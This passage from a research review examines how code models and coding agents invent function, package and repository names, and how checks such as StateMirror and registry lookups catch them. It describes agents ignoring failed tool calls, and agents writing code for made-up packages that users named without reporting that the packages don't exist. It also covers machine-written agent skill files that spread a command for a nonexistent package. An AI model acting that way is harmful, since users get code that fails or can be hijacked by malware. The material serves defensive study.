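With the earlier made-up values ($c = 0.9$, $g = 0.6$, $d = 0.05$), the model invents 10.5% of the names it needs. A check that catches 80% of these inventions reduces the rate the user sees to 2.1%. The check works whether the definition was missing or the model ignored it. But it leaves $g$ at 0.6, so the rate returns to 10.5% wherever the check doesn't run, such as in a settings file that the static analysis can't read. If a tool rejects an answer and asks for another, the new answer may also contain an invented name.

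A mask prevents the model from writing the invented name, but it doesn't lower $g$. It changes only which token is chosen, not the probabilities the model assigns. Without the mask, the model would write `total_with_tax()` again.

Suppose training halves $g$ to 0.3. With the same coverage, the fabrication rate falls only to 7.5%, because the model still doesn't use some of the definitions it has. In this example, the check helps the user more than training does. But training still helps when the context is poor and no check is available. With no coverage, it lowers the rate from 60% to 30%.

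*LLM Ghostbusters* is evidence that training can lower $g$ for public packages, at least on familiar tasks. It is much weaker evidence about project-specific names. The researchers measured how far the trained model's probabilities had moved from the original's. For the smaller model, the change was about 18 times as large in answers about packages as in ordinary code. Spracklen and colleagues count this as a success, because they wanted to leave other abilities alone. But it also suggests that the model didn't become more careful about invented names in general. (The change wasn't confined to packages, either. In answers to general instructions it was about 70% as large as in answers about packages.)

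The training mainly replaced the model's bad guesses with good ones and did not teach it to abstain. This is possible for packages because a public index lists the right answers, but no index lists functions like `gross_total()`.

One alternative is to train the model on the project itself. Google did this with its completion model in 2022, and about 8% of the suggestions in Go still had compilation errors. Tabachnyk and Nikolov point out that such a model can miss code that programmers have added since its training. If someone renamed `gross_total()` after the training, the model might still suggest the old name.

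The other option is to train models to abstain. Spracklen and colleagues describe earlier research by Tan and colleagues that builds refusal into unlearning, so that the model answers with something like "I'm not sure" instead of making up something new. The closest experiment in code completion is Repoformer, which learned to predict when retrieval would improve the result, though that isn't quite the same as noticing that a definition is missing.

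Training a code model to notice when a definition is missing would require many projects, with some of the needed definitions removed. Training would reward the model for searching or asking when a definition was absent, and for using the definition when it was present. Without examples where the definition was present, the model could do well by asking every time. The projects would also have to be new to the model, or it could remember the missing names.

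## Records of coding agents inside real repositories

A coding agent can search the whole project, open any file and run the code. It could therefore look up nearly every name in the project before using it, but it often guesses instead. In Shan and colleagues' SWE-agent logs, more than four in ten runs included at least one tool call based on a false assumption about the project or its environment.

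### What the agents guessed wrong

The logs come from a collection of 80,036 runs on real issues in Python projects. The cloud company Nebius released the collection in 2024 and describes it in *Scaling data collection for training software engineering agents*. A later Nebius page, *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B*, lists the models as Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, two open models from 2024. Current agents may guess wrong far less often, so the kinds of mistake and their consequences are more informative than the error rate.

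Shan and colleagues took at most one failed and one successful run per issue, 4,398 in all. They picked out commands that had failed and editor commands that the agent's software had rejected. Two of the researchers then checked each one against the state of the project at that moment. This method finds only guesses that caused an error, so it misses any invented name in code that the agent wrote but never ran.

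| What the false assumption was about | Share of hallucinated calls |
|---|---|
| A path given to the agent's file editor | 36.2% |
| Another file or folder | 7.2% |
| A module or package to import | 24.5% |
| A function, class or other name in running code | 17.5% |
| The agent's own tools | 14.7% |

More than 85% of the calls involved files or Python names, and a search or directory listing would have resolved many of these beforehand. But guessing isn't always careless. If the editor rejects a guessed path, the agent loses one step, and a search would also have taken a step.

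The models may not have invented every missing name. An import can also fail because a well-known package isn't installed, as happened with NumPy in some of Shan and colleagues' later runs. Importing it fits the definition of fabrication because NumPy didn't exist where the code had to run, but the model correctly named a real package. The paper doesn't separate these cases from invented packages.

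The group closest to the shop's `total_with_tax()` covers functions, classes and other names in running code. Its 1,677 calls make up 1.4% of all calls and occurred in about 11% of the runs.

### What a wrong guess costs

After an error, an agent has evidence that a name is wrong and can look for the right one. Shan and colleagues followed 1,606 cases in which a failed command had an identifiable target, leaving out the rejected editor commands. In 1,120 of them (70%), the agent later ran the intended command successfully with the correct name. The median recovery took 3 steps and 22,400 tokens. The average was about 35,000 tokens because some recoveries took much longer.

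In the other 30%, the agent never retried the command. It typically continued for 18 more steps and then failed the task. The wrong guess may not have caused the failure, since four fifths of the runs in the sample failed, and dropping an import can be the right decision.

However, agents don't always react to errors. *Wink* (2026) is based on hundreds of agent runs from a code editor whose users could mark a run as disliked. The failures it lists include calls to nonexistent tools and cases where the agent ignored a failed tool call and carried on.

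Shan and colleagues built StateMirror, a program that catches an agent's wrong guesses before the agent acts on them. It checks the assumptions behind each call against the project without running anything. For `from dvc import DVC`, it found that the package `dvc` existed but didn't define `DVC`. If an assumption is false, StateMirror sends the agent a warning that identifies it. If it can't determine whether an assumption is true, it lets the call through.

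StateMirror caught 72% of the hallucinated calls in a set of 2,508 calls from failed runs of four agents, and 94% of its warnings were correct. It typically took 1.5 milliseconds per call. Three language models from 2026, given the call and a condensed description of the project, caught only 45% to 54% and typically took about 15 seconds or more. Even a recent model can't reliably judge whether a name exists from a description that may leave it out. StateMirror caught only 53% on successful runs, mainly because more of the errors there depended on runtime behavior.

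The researchers also tested whether agents could use the warnings. For each of 100 hallucinated calls, they gave the agent the state of the project, the call and the warning, but not the error that the call would have caused. The agents corrected 95 of the calls. In four of the five failures, the agent replaced the missing name with a similar one that the package didn't offer either. Seven of the 95 corrections introduced a new false assumption, which left 88 with no detected problem. So agents can usually find the right name when they have information about the project.

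The paper also includes newer runs with Qwen3.8-27B, a 2026 model. On 385 tasks, StateMirror issued warnings for 50 of 3,829 calls (1.3%), and 46 of those calls failed immediately. In a larger set of 475 runs, it found a call worth blocking in 79 (17%). These rates are much lower than the 7.9% of calls and 43.9% of runs in the older logs, but they aren't directly comparable because StateMirror misses some hallucinated calls and the newer tasks come from a different benchmark. The newer model probably hallucinates calls less often, but it still hallucinates some.

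Shan and colleagues replayed each of those 79 runs up to the hallucinated call, blocked the call, gave the agent the warning and let it continue. The table compares the averages for these replays with those for the original runs, in which the agent had to learn from the error.

| | Call allowed to fail | Call blocked with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 739 seconds | 623 seconds |
| Steps per task | 56.0 | 52.7 |
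| Tokens per task | 805,000 | 710,000 |
| Tasks solved | 48 of 79 | 48 of 79 |

Blocking the calls saved effort but didn't increase the number of solved tasks. This would be expected if running the code exposes such guesses anyway and the agent then corrects them. However, 79 tasks may be too few to detect a small effect.

In one of the blocked calls, the agent's test script for Django imported a module named `repro_app`, which didn't exist. After the warning, the agent created the missing definitions. That was reasonable for a temporary test script, but in a project's main code it could duplicate an existing function.

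### Fabrications that reach the finished code

Wrong guesses that an agent corrects take time and money, but they don't reach the user. The logs can't show how many other wrong guesses remain in the finished code, because Shan and colleagues counted only guesses that had caused an error. Two studies examine finished code, but neither tracks an agent as it changes an existing project.

Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, asked GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to repair 832 known bugs in Java projects. The models had no tools, and in the main experiments they saw only the functions that needed changing and some of the project's tests. The researchers inspected 812 of the repairs by hand and found that 65 (8%) used a method, variable or other name that didn't exist. The rate was 10% for Claude, 9% for DeepSeek and 4% for GPT-5.

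All 65 repairs failed to compile, so an agent that built the project would have discovered the mistake at once. In Python, an invented name can go unnoticed until that line runs. Cai and colleagues also report a much higher figure, hallucinations in 72.7% of the repairs, but they define the term very broadly, including repairs that changed the wrong part of the program or fixed only part of the bug. Invented names account for 11% of the cases they count as hallucinations.

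Access to the rest of the project might not have supplied all the missing names. For one bug, the developers' repair introduced a new variable, `removeGlobals`, while the model's repair used `removeGlobal` without declaring it. Cai and colleagues found that many of the invented names came from bugs like this, where the developers had added a helper function or variable outside the code that the model saw. A search of the project would not have found the name, because it didn't exist yet. At most, the search could have shown the model that it had to create the variable itself.

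Related code in the prompt may reduce invented names when the names a repair needs already exist. Invented names occurred in 5% of the inspected repairs when the prompt contained up to 300 related tests, compared with 8% and 11% in two other conditions where it contained only the tests that exposed the bug. Tests call the project's functions, so they may have supplied some of the names. However, the model also had a different additional task in each condition, and the sample for the 11% figure could include the same repair more than once.

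Compiling or running code can expose only what is missing from the machine it runs on. If the code needs a package that is installed on the agent's machine but not on the user's, it works for the agent but fails for the user. An agent therefore has to list the packages its code needs.

Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)*, tested whether coding agents list all the dependencies their projects need. They gave 100 prompts to each of three agents, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and asked for complete new projects in Python, JavaScript or Java. Every prompt stressed that the project had to work on a clean machine and that the agent had to list every dependency. The researchers then installed only the listed packages and tried to run each project. Of the 300 projects, 205 (68.3%) ran without changes.

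Missing entries in the list caused only 10 of the 95 failures. In these cases, the code correctly named real packages, such as `bcrypt` in Python or `express-session` in JavaScript, but the agent hadn't listed them. A check against the public registry would have found nothing wrong, even though the user got an incomplete description of the environment the code needs.

The paper gives two figures for how many projects had an incomplete list, 13% and 4.3%. The lower one is probably correct, because the breakdown by agent and language adds up to 13 of the 300 projects. The paper also reports that projects needed 13.5 times as many packages as the agents declared. Most of the additional packages are needed by the declared packages themselves, and installers normally add those automatically, so the difference isn't a sign of fabrication.

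Most of the other failures were bugs in the code or output too malformed to run. Some of the bugs came from wrong assumptions about where a file was, which would count as fabrication if the path didn't exist. Vangala and colleagues don't count these bugs separately, nor do they count packages that exist nowhere. The study therefore shows that undeclared packages are a fairly rare cause of failure, but it doesn't measure how much invented code the agents delivered.

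### Names from outside the project

A project's files can't supply the name of something the project has never used. An agent has to look that up elsewhere, and whether it does can determine the result. Spira, Cohen and colleagues measured this in *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) with requests to copy a public GitHub repository. The user gives only the repository's name, such as DeepTutor, but its address also includes the owner's name, in this case HKUDS.

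The researchers first asked six models for the command without giving them any tools. For ten popular repositories created in 2025, the models got the address wrong 92.4% of the time. For five famous repositories created between 2013 and 2018, they got it wrong 0.9% of the time. The models had evidently learned the older addresses in training. For the newer ones, they often used the repository's name as the owner's name, as in `deeptutor/deeptutor`.

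Some of the wrong addresses led to a real but different repository, so not all of them were fabrications. In 27% of the answers about recent repositories, even the owner's account didn't exist.

Spira and colleagues then sent similar requests to two coding agents that could search the web. The table gives the results for the recent repositories. The last column excludes runs in which the agent gave no usable address.

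| Agent and model | Runs with a web search | Wrong addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor CLI with four Gemini and GPT models | 59–99% | 1.5–8% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 0% |
| Cursor CLI with Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31% | 71.5% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Flash | about 15% | 82% |

All of these agents could search, but some rarely did. Gemini CLI gave no usable address in 43% of its runs. In some of those runs, it may have asked for the full address, which would have been the right response for an agent that doesn't search.

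A further test with Cursor CLI varied the wording of the request. Across three models and five repositories, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the agent had searched. When the same models hadn't searched, only 4 of 442 were correct. The agents decided for themselves when to search, so the two groups may differ in other ways, but a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Searching supplied the missing name, but having search available didn't make the models more careful when they skipped it.

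Small changes in wording affected whether an agent searched. When the user wrote "clone" and the name of the repository librepods, Gemini 3 Flash searched in 95% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in none. When the user asked the agent to print a command for cloning it, Gemini searched in only 10% of runs and Claude in 80%. Gemini's error rate rose accordingly from 6% to 90%, and Claude's fell from 100% to 20%. A user who tested only one of these requests would misjudge how reliable each model was.

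Search doesn't always help. Another project had a name similar to that of the antigravity-manager repository, and in several conditions the agent got about half of the addresses wrong even though it usually searched.

### Agents and invented packages

*Slopsquatting* (Park, 2025), a report from the security company Trend Micro, compares how often chat models and agents invent packages. A language model wrote 100 web-development tasks, each requiring several of the latest Python libraries. Park gave them to 11 chat models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. He then took the ten tasks that produced the most invented packages and ran them by hand on Claude Code, Codex and the code editor Cursor.

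The chat models invented no packages on most tasks, but on some they invented two to four. According to Park, Claude Code and Codex cut the rate of invented packages roughly in half. Cursor, which also had services for current documentation, planning help and live web search, had the lowest rate.

This comparison probably overstates the agents' advantage. Chance affects how many packages a model invents on a given task, so the ten worst results are partly bad luck. The same chat models would probably also have done better if Park had run them on those ten tasks again. Ten tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and Trend Micro sells protection against threats of this kind. The tasks were also much harder than ordinary programming questions, on which Churilov found that chat models in 2026 invented roughly 4% to 5% of the packages they mentioned.

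None of the three services connected directly to PyPI, although Park writes that Cursor checked every package against a live index. In one task, Cursor listed `serverless` and `serverless-python-requirements` as Python packages, although `serverless-python-requirements` is a JavaScript plugin. A PyPI lookup would have caught both errors, but a web search could find pages that mention the names and seem to confirm that the packages exist.

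The tasks themselves also contained invented names. Park's report prints five tasks in full, each with an agent's answer. The answers include 11 packages that Park couldn't find in the registry, 8 of which correspond to libraries that the task had told the agent to use. For example, one task asked for "WaveSocket" and "AuthFusion", and Codex listed `wavesocket` and `authfusion`. Park explains names like `wavesocket` as agents joining familiar word parts, but here the model that wrote the task had already joined them, and the agent only copied the result.

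So the experiment partly measures whether agents accept a false name from the user, as chat models often do. Dasu and colleagues found that even MiniMax-M3, the model that fabricated least in their tests, described the made-up package `@secure-io/sanitize` as a Microsoft library. An agent can look the name up, but it must then report that the package doesn't exist instead of just writing the code as requested. In three of Park's five examples, the agent's list of packages still contained made-up names from the task.

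Park also describes a case in which the tool invented a package without such a prompt. He asked OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent that searches the web, for a simple web application. The program stopped with an error when run, and the agent recommended installing `starlette-reverse-proxy`, a package that didn't exist, so the fix would have failed too.

### An invented package in project files

An agent can also pick up a false name from the files it reads. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido described such a case in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. The name was `react-codeshift`, supposedly a JavaScript package for updating programs built with React, a user interface library. No such package existed, and the name seems to combine those of two real tools, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`.

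Eriksen traced the name `react-codeshift` to a change made to a public repository in October 2025. The change added 47 *skills*, files of instructions that agents read before doing a particular kind of task. A language model had written the skills, apparently without human review. At least two contained commands that would download and run `react-codeshift`, with plausible paths to files inside the package.

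By January, the name appeared in 237 repositories. Almost all were direct copies of the original repository or contained files copied from it. One user had put the file into more than 30 repositories, and somebody had translated it into Japanese. The figure therefore measures how widely people copied the instructions, not how often models invented the name.

On 14 January Eriksen registered the name, so that nobody could publish malware under it, and tracked its downloads. The package had about 74 on the first day, mostly from automatic systems that copy or scan every new package, and one to four a day after that. Other unused names he had registered usually had no downloads after the first day, so he concluded that agents were following the instructions. This is plausible, but download figures don't identify who ran a command, and people could have followed them too.

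In this case, more local context makes fabrication more likely. An agent that reads the skill and runs the command is using grounding as intended, because it takes the name from the project rather than from memory.

Until 14 January, a registry lookup would have exposed the mistake. Since then, the package has existed as a harmless placeholder, so the lookup succeeds. An agent would now notice the mistake only by looking inside the package and finding none of the files the instructions mention.
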